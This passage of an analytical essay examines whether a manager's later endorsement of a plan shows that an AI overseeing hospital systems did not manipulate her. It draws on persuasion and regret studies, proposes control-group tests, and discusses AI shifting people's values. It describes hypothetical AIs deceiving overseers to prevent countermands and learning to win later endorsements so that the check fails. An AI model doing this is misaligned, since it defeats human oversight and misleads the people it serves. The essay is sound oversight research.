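On day 30 the manager orders the transfer to continue and says letting it stand was her own decision. How much her answer proves depends on how often a manager the AI had manipulated would give the same one.

Suppose that 90% of managers who chose freely later endorse their decision, and that 70% of manipulated managers do too. The likelihood ratio of an endorsement is then

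*0.90 / 0.70 ≈ 1.29*

The hospital multiplies this ratio by the odds it would have given before the interview. If it thought a free choice and a manipulated one equally likely, the odds were 1 to 1. An endorsement raises them to 1.29 to 1, or a 56% chance that the choice was free. For a repudiation, the ratio is 0.10 / 0.30, or about 0.33, and the chance falls to 25%. A repudiation moves the estimate much further because it is the rarer answer, and manipulated managers give it three times as often as managers who chose freely.

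Both percentages are illustrative, but the earlier examples imply about 70%. Of 100 managers, 60 would have let the plan stand without the AI's influence, and the AI talked another 38 into doing so. Suppose it deceived all 98. If 90% of the 60 later endorse the decision, but only 39% of the 38 do (the share after the persuasion has faded for a month), then about 69 of the 98, or 70%, endorse it. Most of those endorsements come from managers who heard the same false claims but would have decided the same way without them.

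The table keeps the rate for free managers at 90% and varies the other one, starting from an even chance.

| Manipulated managers who endorse | Chance the choice was free after an endorsement | Chance after a repudiation |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 75% | 13% |
| 50% | 64% | 17% |
| 70% | 56% | 25% |
| 85% | 51% | 40% |
| 90% | 50% | 50% |
| 95% | 49% | 67% |

If manipulated managers endorse their choices 90% of the time, the same rate as free managers, the answer doesn't help show whether a choice was free. If they endorse more often than that, perhaps because they feel a stronger need to defend what they did, an endorsement is slight evidence that the choice was not free.

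An endorsement also does little to reduce suspicion based on other evidence. If the hospital were already 80% sure from the chat log that the AI manipulated her, an endorsement at the original rates would only lower that to 76%. Raising an even chance that she chose freely to 95% would take a ratio of 19, so fewer than 5 in 100 manipulated managers could endorse. Twelve independent endorsements with a ratio of 1.29 each would also be enough, but twelve answers from the same manager aren't independent.

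### People who had no choice

No one has measured the 70% for people who oversee an AI. Psychiatry is one place to look for a substitute figure, because hospitals sometimes admit patients against their will and researchers have later asked those patients whether the admission was right.

Many psychiatric patients later endorse their involuntary admission. In England, 40% of 396 patients thought a year later that their admission had been justified. Across eleven European countries, the share who thought it right ranged from 39% to 71% after one month and from 46% to 86% after three. *Use of Coercive Measures during Involuntary Psychiatric Admission and Treatment Outcomes* reports that 62.6% of 1,353 patients in ten countries approved after three months.

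The same data show how faintly coercion can register in a later verdict. Among patients whom staff had medicated by force, 57.7% approved of their admission, compared with 64.6% of the others. Someone trying to infer from a patient's approval that staff had not used forced medication would have a likelihood ratio of 1.12. (Staff didn't choose whom to medicate at random, so the gap may partly reflect how ill the patients were.)

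The result depends heavily on how the question is worded. *Experiences of coercion amongst involuntary mental health care users in KwaZulu-Natal* reports that 73% of patients at two South African hospitals had felt coerced. By the time they left, two thirds recognised that they had needed to be there, but only a little over a third were pleased to have been there.

Unlike the manager, these patients knew that someone else had made the decision, so they had no choice of their own to justify. A manipulated manager who believes she chose may therefore endorse more readily than they did. But many of the patients had recovered, and some may have approved because treatment helped, which is a reason the manager doesn't have. The English patients who were more satisfied with their care in the first week were more likely to call the admission justified a year later. Only about half of those interviewed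 at the start took part in the follow-up interview, and patients who stayed angry may have avoided it.

The 62.6% figure shows that most people in a group can call something right when they had no choice about it, but it doesn't estimate how often a manipulated manager would endorse a choice.

### How often people regret ordinary decisions

The nearest evidence for the other rate, the 90%, concerns patients who made their own medical decisions. Researchers often measure these patients' regret on a scale from 0 to 100. *Extent and Predictors of Decision Regret about Health Care Decisions* (Becerra Pérez, Menear and colleagues, 2016) reviewed 59 studies and found an average score of 16.5, which is low.

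Regret varies widely around that average from one decision to another. In *More primary care patients regret health decisions if they experienced decisional conflict*, 43% of patients had no regret about a decision they made with a family doctor or similar practitioner, 45% had mild regret, and 12% had moderate or strong regret. Among the 1,373 Canadians surveyed in *People Living with Chronic Pain Experience a High Prevalence of Decision Regret*, 49.7% had an important level of regret about the hardest decision they had faced over their pain, such as whether to have surgery.

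If we put these numbers into the formula, the ratio depends on which patients stand in for free choosers. If moderate or strong regret counts as repudiation, 88% of the primary-care patients endorsed their decision, compared with 62.6% of the involuntary patients. That gives a ratio of 1.4, close to the invented example. If we use the chronic-pain patients instead, only about half endorsed their decision, so the ratio drops to 0.8 and an endorsement becomes evidence of coercion.

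Neither calculation means anything, because the groups faced different decisions, had different illnesses and answered different questions. The hospital needs both rates from people who faced the same kind of decision and answered the same question.

### A book or a dollar

One recent experiment collected both rates in the same setting. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 American ebook readers chose a book they expected to receive. Some used a search page and others talked to a chatbot. A fifth of the books, picked at random, were secretly "sponsored". The search page listed the sponsored books first. One version of the chatbot also listed them first and described them neutrally, while another had instructions to persuade people to choose them.

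With the persuasive chatbot, 61.2% of people chose a sponsored book, compared with 26.8% with the neutral chatbot and 22.4% with the search page. Everyone then decided whether to keep the book or swap it for a dollar. After that, the researchers explained the experiment, revealed which books were sponsored, and offered the same swap again.

| How people chose | Kept the book at first | Change after the explanation | Keepers lost |
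|---|---|---|---|
| Search page | 33.1% | −1.2 points | 4% |
| Neutral chatbot | 30.3% | −3.2 points | 11% |
| Persuasive chatbot | 37.6% | −5.2 points | 14% |

(The last column divides the change by the starting rate. It is a net figure, since a few people may have switched from the dollar to the book.)

Before the explanation, people who had talked to the persuasive chatbot kept their books about as often as everyone else. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbot had really convinced them, rather than made them comply grudgingly. For the hospital, this means an endorsement without a debriefing would not have shown whether the choice was free.

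Keeping the book was still weak evidence of a free choice after the explanation. With the search page as the comparison, the likelihood ratio is 0.96 / 0.86, or about 1.1, which raises the probability that the choice was free from 50% to 53%. Giving up the book lowers it from 50% to 21%.

If the neutral chatbot is the comparison, giving up the book lowers an even chance only to 43%. That chatbot had barely affected which books people chose, yet many of its users also lost interest when they learned that it had been promoting some of them. Part of the reaction therefore seems to be annoyance at the discovery. The estimates are also imprecise. The drop for the search page could be zero, and the 2-point difference between the chatbots could be due to chance.

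The persuasive chatbot redirected only about 39 in every 100 users, and many others would have chosen the same kind of book anyway, which dilutes its result. If the redirected users accounted for all of the extra reaction compared with the search page, and had at first kept their books as often as other users, then about 30% of those who kept their books later gave them up, which would match the invented 70%. But users of the neutral chatbot also reacted, though nobody had redirected them, so the true figure is probably lower than 30%.

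The experiment took about 11 minutes and the second choice came straight after the explanation, so it tested debriefing without a cooling-off period. Taking the dollar shows only that a person doesn't value the book very much, not that they think the choice wasn't their own.

### What Claude's users said afterwards

The largest body of evidence about real AI users comes from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) had AI models classify 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 by whether they could distort the user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

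They then applied the same classification to more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a larger share of thumbs up than average. The share was below average when users had acted on Claude's advice or adopted its values and come to regret it.

This result is largely built into the definitions, so it is weak evidence that regret exposes bad influence. The classifier counted an action as distorted only if the user expressed regret or resentment, or recognised that the action didn't reflect their own judgment. It left out anyone who sent a message drafted by Claude that went against their own values and never realised it. The study therefore can't show what share of manipulated users regret their choices, just as a count of reported burglaries can't show what share of burglaries people report.

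The results for false beliefs are more useful because their definition didn't require regret. Most users who had adopted a false belief and acted on it still held it, and Anthropic notes that they kept rating their conversations favourably. Nobody had corrected them, so they resemble a manager whose hospital asks for her verdict without debriefing her first.

Sharma and colleagues list several other limits. They saw each conversation in isolation, so they missed anyone who regretted an action later and didn't come back to say so. Users chose whether to rate a conversation, and each rating covered the whole conversation. The data come from one company's chatbot. The classifiers also make mistakes, although more than 95% of their severity ratings were within one level of a human's.

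Many of these users had also asked Claude to decide for them or write their messages. Relying on a chatbot for romantic decisions may be unwise, but it is different from being deceived by one, so even the users who expressed regret aren't a sample of manipulated people in the sense that matters for the hospital.

### Building a comparison group

The hospital needs some managers to decide without the AI's influence so that it can measure its own two rates. It moves its patient records only once, so it can't have 60 managers decide on that transfer. It can instead use a series of similar decisions, such as whether to change the supplier of linen or scheduling software, and toss a coin before each one to decide whether the manager discusses it with the AI.

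How much an answer proves depends partly on what the other managers do instead. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) provides a partial model. It randomly assigned 1,400 US adults to an AI that flattered them, one that challenged them, a neutral one or none at all. The first three groups had 12 conversations about personal problems over three weeks, while the last only filled in surveys at the start and end. A difference between the flattered group and the group with no AI could come from the flattery or from the conversations themselves. Comparing the flattered group with the neutral group separates the two.

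The hospital's comparison managers should likewise talk to someone. An independent engineer could answer their questions from the original documents, for as long as the AI would have. If these managers only read the notice, an honest AI that explained plans well could look manipulative by comparison. Suppose that 60 of 100 managers would let a plan stand after only reading the notice, and 80 would after an honest explanation. The extra 20 are probably less keen on the plan, so they are more likely than the other 60 to have second thoughts later.

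Becerra Pérez and colleagues found that people who felt torn when deciding were more likely to regret the decision. The hospital should therefore compare managers who gave a plan similar ratings before they talked to anyone. Both groups should also wait equally long before the interview, and the interviewer shouldn't know which managers talked to the AI.

The hospital still needs to know how often manipulated managers endorse their decisions. Suppose that 90% of managers endorse their decisions in both groups. The AI may have manipulated nobody, or it may have manipulated many managers who endorse just as often as free ones. To tell these apart, the hospital needs a third group of managers that it knows an AI has manipulated. It could run drills on made-up decisions, with managers who have agreed in advance that the AI in some drills will have instructions to mislead them. If only 70% of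 the misled managers endorse their decisions after a debriefing and a month's wait, the test can detect at least that kind of manipulation. If 90% do, it can't, and the hospital should stop relying on the test.

### How many managers it takes

The number of managers the hospital needs depends mostly on the size of the gap. The table assumes that 90% of the comparison group endorse, and uses the usual standards of an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of a false positive when there is none.

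| Endorsement among managers who talked to the AI | Managers needed in each group | Time to test that many at 20 a month |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | about 60 | 3 months |
| 80% | about 200 | 10 months |
| 85% | about 690 | nearly 3 years |
| 88.1% | about 4,200 | more than 17 years |

The last row is plausible. The first row assumes that the AI manipulates every manager it talks to. If it manipulates 95 in every 1,000 and leaves the rest free, 88.1% of all managers will endorse their choice. An AI that manipulates only occasionally would go unnoticed at a single hospital for years, but 210 hospitals pooling their results could test 4,200 managers in a month.

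The numbers are calculated as if each answer came from a different person. If the same six managers supply all 60 answers, one stubborn manager could account for most of the gap.

The test is therefore more useful for judging an AI's overall record than for judging one decision. Suppose that 54 of 60 comparison managers endorse their decisions and 42 of the 60 who talked to the AI do. A gap this large would occur by chance less than once in a hundred times, which is ample reason to investigate the AI. But the answers don't show which of the 42 it manipulated, and each of those endorsements is still as weak a piece of evidence as it was before. The hospital could reasonably restrict the AI on this evidence while remaining unsure about the patient-records transfer.

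### Repudiations with innocent causes

A repudiation is stronger evidence than an endorsement, but most repudiations may still be false alarms if manipulation is rare. Take 1,000 decisions, 50 of them manipulated, and the original rates of 90% and 70%:

| | Endorse | Repudiate |
|---|---|---|
| 950 free decisions | 855 | 95 |
| 50 manipulated decisions | 35 | 15 |

Of the 110 repudiations, 95 come from managers who chose freely, and the test misses 35 of the 50 manipulated decisions.

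A bad outcome makes people more likely to repudiate a choice they made freely. Becerra Pérez and colleagues list poor physical health afterwards among the predictors of regret, and a supplier's collapse could easily have a similar effect on the manager. If the collapse led half of the would-be endorsers in both groups to repudiate the decision instead, 55% of free managers and 65% of manipulated ones would repudiate it. A repudiation would then lower an even chance that the choice was free only to 46%, instead of to 25%.

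A manager may also have a good reason to change her mind, such as new information. She might learn on day 20 that the new supplier has lost its security certificate. If the supplier lost it after the 48 hours, her repudiation isn't evidence about the AI's conduct. But if the supplier lost it the month before and the AI knew and didn't mention it, her repudiation suggests that the AI left out something relevant.

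Other managers repudiate their choice only because they have changed their minds. A manager might be more cautious in March than in February, with no new facts and no complaint about the AI. The hospital can't identify these cases individually, but they should be about as common in the comparison group. If 10% of comparison managers repudiate their choice and 18% of those who talked to the AI do, ordinary changes of mind probably account for 10 of the 18 percentage points.

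The hospital could sort individual cases by adapting the rules that Sharma and colleagues gave their classifier. The classifier counted a user's regret only if the user connected it to something Claude had said or done. It didn't count regret about an outcome or about technical advice that just didn't work, and it labeled unclear cases "unknown". Someone who doesn't know which managers talked to the AI could apply similar rules to the managers' reasons.

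The rules have a drawback, because a manipulated manager who doesn't realise what influenced her will blame something else. The hospital should therefore report both the total number of repudiations and the number that managers attribute to the influence. If only the second number is higher among managers who talked to the AI, they may just have found something convenient to blame.

If the manager repudiates her first decision, the held transfer stops, whether the AI manipulated her or she merely reconsidered. Not knowing which happened matters when the hospital wants to use her answer as evidence against the AI, so it should check the chat log before doing that.

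### Whether anyone has run the test

A limited search in late 2026 found no study that has run this test on real or simulated oversight decisions, though it may have missed some. The closest experiments it found each lack at least one essential part of the test.

Salvi and colleagues' study had a comparison group, a debriefing and a second choice, but it had no waiting period and gave participants nothing to oversee. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 488 people sought advice from an AI that was secretly pursuing a harmful aim. Some of them saw alerts during the chat about the AI's manipulative tactics and hidden incentives. Their beliefs moved 78% less towards the AI's aim than the beliefs of people who saw no alerts, and they thought its advice was more biased. This is good evidence that exposing manipulation while it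 is happening can weaken its effect, but it doesn't show what people who get no alerts think of their choices a month later.

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 2,302 people at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. Of those who discussed a personal matter with GPT-4o for 20 minutes, 75% said they had followed its advice. The researchers contacted people again after a wait of two to three weeks, but to measure their well-being, not to ask whether they stood by what they had done.

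A first study of oversight could be small. Volunteers could supervise a simulated office AI that announces a plan and gives them time to stop it. Some would discuss the plan with an honest AI and others with one instructed to keep them from stopping it. A month later, after a debriefing, both groups would say whether they stood by letting the plan go ahead.

If the true rates were 90% and 70%, the researchers would need about 60 answers from each group, counting only people who let the plan stand and later came back. If 80% of the honest group and 98% of the other let it stand, and two thirds of those people return, as in the ten-month persuasion study, the researchers would have to recruit about 113 people for the first group and 92 for the second. That is a small experiment by the standards of the persuasion research, and it would replace the two invented percentages with measured ones,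 at least for volunteers with little at stake.

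## When the AI changes the person's values or aims at the later verdict

The debriefing, the wait and the careful questions all depend on the manager wanting the same things on day 30 as she did before she talked to the AI. If the AI has changed what she cares about, it may have done so without making any false claims, and correcting any it did make won't change her back.

Suppose that before the notice arrived, security made up 60% of her judgment of a supplier and value for money 40%. During the 48 hours the AI talks a lot about tight budgets and closed wards, all of it true, and she ends up weighting security at 40% and value at 60%. An independent engineer has scored both suppliers out of 100:

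| | Security | Value for money | Overall, by her earlier priorities | Overall, by her later priorities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old supplier | 80 | 40 | 64 | 56 |
| New supplier | 40 | 90 | 60 | 70 |

She should stop the transfer according to her earlier priorities but let it go ahead according to her later ones, and on day 30 she will sincerely say it should go ahead. Her approval is circular because she is judging the AI's influence by standards she got from that influence. This differs from entrenchment, which makes her approve of the decision because she made it. Her new priorities would lead her to approve of it even if a stranger had made it.

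Mele's Sally, who woke up with a killer's values, is the extreme case. Milder changes are more plausible, since five minutes with a chatbot shifted people's moral ratings in the small Hong Kong experiment. Sharma and colleagues found no clear case of Claude leading a user into value judgments that weren't the user's own. But they warn that such cases are easy to miss, because people can lose themselves in a relationship and not realise it until years later.

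### A model in which people's wants can change

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) allows for changes in what a person wants, which most methods of training AI treat as fixed. In its model, a person has a reward function, a rule that scores each of the AI's actions by how much the person approves of it. The scores depend on the person's state of mind, written θ, which includes beliefs and moods as well as preferences. The AI's actions can change θ, and the person may then score the same action differently.

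In their main example, an AI decides again and again whether to show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. If it does, Bob is a conspiracy theorist at the next step. If it doesn't, he goes back to his usual self. These are his scores:

| | AI shows him conspiracy theories | AI does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's usual self | −100 | 10 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | 100 | −100 |

Bob's usual self doesn't want the AI to show him this material even if he later comes to enjoy it, but the converted Bob wants the AI to always show it to him, including when he has stopped believing it.

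To say which policy is best for Bob, someone has to decide which Bob does the scoring. Write *r(aₜ, θ)* for the score that a person in state θ gives to the AI's action at step *t*, and Σ for the sum over all *n* steps. Bob starts in state θ₀, is in state θₜ at step *t*, and ends in state θₙ. Without the AI's influence he would have been in state θ*ₜ at step *t*. The table works out the totals over three days, with one step a day:

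| Who scores the AI | Total | Always show | Never show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward: Bob as he is each day | Σ *r(aₜ, θₜ)* | 100 | 30 |
| Initial reward: Bob as he was at the start | Σ *r(aₜ, θ₀)* | −300 | 30 |
| Final reward: Bob as he is at the end | Σ *r(aₜ, θₙ)* | 300 | 30 |
| Natural-shift reward: Bob as he would have been without the AI | Σ *r(aₜ, θ*ₜ)* | −300 | 30 |

(If nobody knows how Bob would have changed without the AI, natural-shift reward averages over the possibilities.)

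Under real-time reward, converting Bob loses the AI 100 on the first day and gains it 100 on each day after that, so converting him gives the higher total from the third day on. Under final reward, converting him is better even if the AI has only one day, since it scores 100 and leaving him alone scores 10. Under both initial and natural-shift reward, the AI does better by leaving him alone.

### Why a retrospective score gives the AI "carte blanche"

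Of the four, final reward is closest to the hospital's test, because the manager judges everything at the end. The case for it is decent, since people often understand a choice better after living with it. Nagaraj (2025), in *A comment on “Algorithms as a Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium”*, asks whether to measure people's welfare by what they endorse on immediate reflection or much later, and gives the example of a seventy-year-old who realises that experience hasn't borne out an old choice.

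But if only the last self's score counts, earlier objections don't count against the AI. Bob's horror on the first day lowers the real-time total by 100 but doesn't affect the final score. An AI could do things he hates for 29 days as long as it wins him over by the thirtieth. Carroll and colleagues therefore describe final reward as "carte blanche" for influence. They think the usual way of training chatbots resembles it, because human raters compare answers after reading them. Such training would reward a chatbot for flattering the rater or hiding information.

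The original self is not always the one to trust, as the paper shows with another example that has the same scores as Bob's. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. While tired, she scores a nudge at −100. Once she has exercised, she scores it at 100 and wants the AI to nudge her in future even when she is tired. Many people would side with the energised Diana and with the original Bob, but no rule based only on the scores can favour both.

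### Behaviour doesn't show whose preferences they are

The hospital can't find out what the manager really wants just by watching what she does. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a set of preferences plus a planner, the process that turns preferences into actions. They show that for any behaviour and any preferences, some planner would produce that behaviour from those preferences. For example, someone who keeps losing at chess may want to win but play badly, or may want to lose and be losing on purpose.

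Choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour doesn't help identify what she wants. In a sensible account, she wants certain things and pursues them imperfectly. But an account in which she wants the exact opposite and plans exactly backwards is about as simple and predicts the same behaviour.

They apply this to an AI that can override a person's preferences. Suppose the manager would stop the transfer if left alone but lets it stand after talking to the AI. At least three explanations fit:

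- What she wants depends on whether she has talked to the AI, and she acts sensibly on it either way.
- The AI took over her judgment, but happened to steer her towards exactly what she now wants.
- She wants what she always wanted, and the AI pushed her into acting against it.

The verdict on day 30 doesn't escape this problem, because answering an interviewer is also behaviour. All three explanations can predict a yes.

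People still judge one another's motives every day, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about what humans want and how they go wrong, and that these assumptions can't have been learned from behaviour alone. The hospital has to make such assumptions too, and should write them down. It can also look at how the manager reached her decision. In one of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, a poker player calls a bet. She may want the money and have calculated the odds, or she may want her opponent to win and have judged from his confidence that he will. Knowing her reasoning would help distinguish these motives, even though both lead to the same call. The manager's note and the chat log give the hospital a partial view of her reasoning, provided that her words mean what they seem to.

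Their model also shows why an AI might override someone while trying to satisfy her. Say that leaving the manager alone is worth 60 points by her original priorities. Changing her is worth 55 by those priorities and 200 by a new set that is very easy to satisfy. Even if the AI thinks there is only a 5% chance that the new set is what she really wants, changing her has the higher expected value:

*0.05 × 200 + 0.95 × 55 = 62.25*

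### Benefiting from the verdict or aiming at it

An AI can benefit from entrenchment without causing it. If developers rewarded the hospital's AI only for avoiding countermands, training would favour whatever prevents them within 48 hours. Some managers would later endorse their choice because they had made it, but training would not have selected the AI's arguments for that effect.

Rewarding the AI for endorsements on day 30 would change what it learns. Take two invented ways of making the case to 100 managers:

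| | Let the plan stand after 48 hours | Endorse that decision on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Frighten them about the budget | 90 | 50 |
| Tell them that good managers care about value | 80 | 72 |

The budget scare works better for an AI that needs to avoid countermands, but an AI that needs endorsements does better by changing how managers see their job. It might also get them to explain the plan to colleagues, or let them feel that the plan was their idea. Nagaraj notes that people value outcomes more and regret them less when they feel they own the decision. The developers don't have to intend any of this, because training strengthens whatever behavior tends to come before a high score.

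An AI might also aim at the verdict without any such training. If it is trying to make its plans succeed and has read the hospital's procedures, it can infer that a repudiation would stop the transfer. It can then favour arguments that will stay persuasive, even if nobody tells it when the interview is or how the questions are worded.

This would bring the test's likelihood ratio close to 1. In the earlier example, where 70% of manipulated managers endorse their decisions, an AI that learned to raise that share to 88% would reduce the ratio from 1.29 to 1.02. The hospital's drills should therefore include some in which the AI is told to get the manager to endorse the decision later. Drills with an AI that only tries to prevent a countermand would make the test look better than it is.

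### When hindsight makes an AI more honest

Even so, later judgments can be better training signals than immediate ones. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained chatbots to advise shoppers who couldn't see the products' features. Ordinary training rewarded a chatbot for how satisfied the shopper was right after the conversation. In their alternative, hindsight simulation, the shopper gave a rating only after seeing a simulation of what they would buy and whether it met their needs. Another language model played the shopper during training.

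In one experiment, training on immediate ratings brought satisfaction to 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1 while the real benefit to shoppers fell to −0.71. Training on hindsight gave a satisfaction of 0.41 and a benefit of 0.18. When the researchers then tried chatbots trained in the two ways on 200 people, those people were about equally satisfied until they learned what they had bought:

| | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on hindsight |
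|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction afterwards | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

(The benefit is −1 if the product lacks the feature the shopper needs, 0 if they buy nothing, and up to 1 for the cheapest suitable product. Buyers showed regret by returning the item.)

This is good evidence that training on hindsight can discourage lying. In one example, the chatbot trained on immediate ratings claimed that two products had the 8K resolution the shopper wanted, while the one trained on hindsight admitted that none did.

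The method assumes that the shopper's preferences stay fixed. In the human study, the researchers told participants what they needed, so the chatbot had little chance to change those needs. A real salesman could persuade a shopper that 8K resolution doesn't matter, and the shopper would then be happy in hindsight with an ordinary television. The method also assumes that the chatbot's words can't distort the outcome the rater sees, which Liang and colleagues ensured by simulating outcomes separately from the conversation. At the hospital, this assumption could fail if the AI writes the reports on the new supplier.

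The two models also have different implications for waiting. Liang and colleagues prove that if preferences are fixed, feedback gets closer to the ideal the further ahead the rater can see. If preferences can change, a longer wait may also give the AI more time to change them.

### Keeping the verdict out of training

Developers can guard against this by never training the AI on what managers say on day 30. This removes the direct reward for getting a manager's endorsement, but an indirect one may remain. If the hospital delays the transfer until the manager endorses it, an AI rewarded for completed projects still gains from her endorsement. The developers would also have to stop rewarding completion. They could instead reward the AI based on how an independent engineer rates its plans from the original documents.

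The drawback is losing the kind of improvement that hindsight gave the shopping chatbots. The hospital may still keep much of it by training the AI on facts, such as how many outages the new supplier had and whether it lost any files, instead of on approval. These measures should be fixed in advance so that the AI can't gain by changing what the manager wants. They would still miss benefits that nobody thought to measure.

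The safeguard also doesn't prevent accidental changes. Even if nobody rewards an AI for endorsements, it may make managers care less about security by talking about budgets all year.

One warning sign would be that endorsements rise but the plans don't improve, like the gap between satisfaction and real benefit in the shopping experiments. If endorsements rise from 80% to 92% after a software update while the engineer's ratings stay the same, the hospital should suspect that the AI has become better at winning endorsements. To detect a change of that size reliably, the hospital would need about 130 verdicts from before the update and another 130 from after it, which would take six to seven months of testing on each side.

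### Holding the AI to the earlier self's priorities

The hospital can also ask the manager to write down her priorities before she reads the notice, then apply them on day 30 to the correct facts about both suppliers. This is better than relying only on her first rating of the plan, which she may have rated badly for lack of information. In the opening example, the old supplier scores 64 and the new one 60 under her original priorities, which shows that her endorsement depends on her new ones.

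But this lets a person's earlier self permanently overrule her later one. Imagine a manager who thinks little about privacy until the AI shows her the true story of a patient whose violent ex-husband found her new address in a leaked medical record. The manager comes to care about privacy and wants a safer, more expensive supplier. That is real moral learning, but her recorded priorities would still take precedence. Carroll and colleagues give a similar example of a therapy chatbot that serves a man's initial wishes and so encourages the unhealthy thoughts he already had.

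The AI may have influenced the earlier self too. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist at the start, optimizing for his initial reward means keeping him one. Asking him again every year won't help, because he'll keep saying he likes being one. A manager who has used the AI for months has the same problem, so the hospital should record her priorities before she first works with it.

An AI that serves a person's earlier self can also change that person. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man wants above all to be a poet, although he would hate the life. An AI that maximises his initial reward pushes him into that life and keeps him in it, even though he is miserable.

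The record could also include the kinds of change she would welcome. A manager might write that patients' experiences should be able to change her priorities but repeated warnings about the budget should not. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't represent such wishes directly, because its reward functions score the AI's actions rather than changes in a person's state of mind.

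### Requiring both selves to approve

Adding up the two selves' scores would invite exaggeration. Bob's usual self could lower his −100 to −1,000 to protect himself, and the converted Bob could answer with 10,000. Carroll and colleagues propose a stricter rule called unambiguous desirability. The AI may follow a policy only if every self that the person could become rates it at least as highly as doing nothing:

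*expected score of the policy under θ ≥ expected score of doing nothing under θ, for every reachable θ*

At the hospital, the new supplier would have to score at least as well as the old one on both the earlier and the later priorities. It currently fails because it scores 60 to the old supplier's 64 on the earlier ones. If it raised its security score from 40 to 60, it would win 72 to 64 on the earlier priorities and 78 to 56 on the later ones. This rule is attractive because an AI that wants its plan approved has to improve the plan and can't succeed just by changing the manager's priorities.

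The drawback is a strong bias towards doing nothing, which always passes because the rule compares it with itself. No other policy passes in Bob's case, which seems right, but none passes in Diana's either, so she never gets her nudge. The privacy-minded manager also can't change suppliers if her earlier self would have preferred the cheap one. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that the rule would often recommend inaction in real situations, and argue that influence on people's preferences is neither bad in itself nor avoidable.

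It also isn't always clear what counts as doing nothing. If the old supplier is about to close, leaving the records there is risky, yet the rule would treat it as the safe default. The rule also covers every self the AI could have produced, but the hospital can ask only the two it has met.

### Comparing with how she would have changed anyway

People's priorities shift even without an AI, and the comparison group can show by how much. If managers who talked to an independent engineer moved from 60% to 58% on security over the 30 days, while similar managers who talked to the AI moved from 60% to 45%, the AI probably accounts for about 13 points of the 15-point drop. This estimate doesn't depend on whose priorities are right.

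Using the comparison group's priorities as the standard is more questionable. It assumes that a manager can't learn anything worthwhile from the AI that she wouldn't have learned anyway. Managers without the AI are also subject to biased influences, such as suppliers who take them to lunch. And following this standard would still lead the would-be poet into a miserable life, because he would have kept his ambition without the AI.

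The comparison also gets harder as more people use the same AI. If it has changed what everyone at the hospital values, managers who never talked to it about suppliers will have picked up its priorities from colleagues. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends the question from a single user to populations, whose norms change as people influence one another.

### Using the safeguards together

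Kanwal and Tran treat later endorsement as one requirement among several. They would have an AI pursue its best estimate of a person's well-being within limits. One limit caps how strongly the person may wish, at the end, that the AI had taken a readily available alternative. Others are meant to restrict manipulation and keep short-term wants from undermining deeper values. They present this as a starting point, and nobody can yet measure most of these quantities reliably.

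A simpler version would work for the hospital. If a plan is best by both her earlier and her later priorities, the change in her values made no difference, and the hospital can treat her verdict as usual. If it is best only by the later ones, the hospital keeps any irreversible action on hold and asks people who never discussed the plan with the AI to examine what changed her mind. They might accept a change caused by a patient's story that they can check, but reject one caused by two days of warnings about closed wards that the AI chose because she used to work on one. Their review takes time and brings in their own values, so it makes sense only for high-stakes decisions. For smaller, reversible ones, the hospital can let her new priorities stand and see whether she keeps them.
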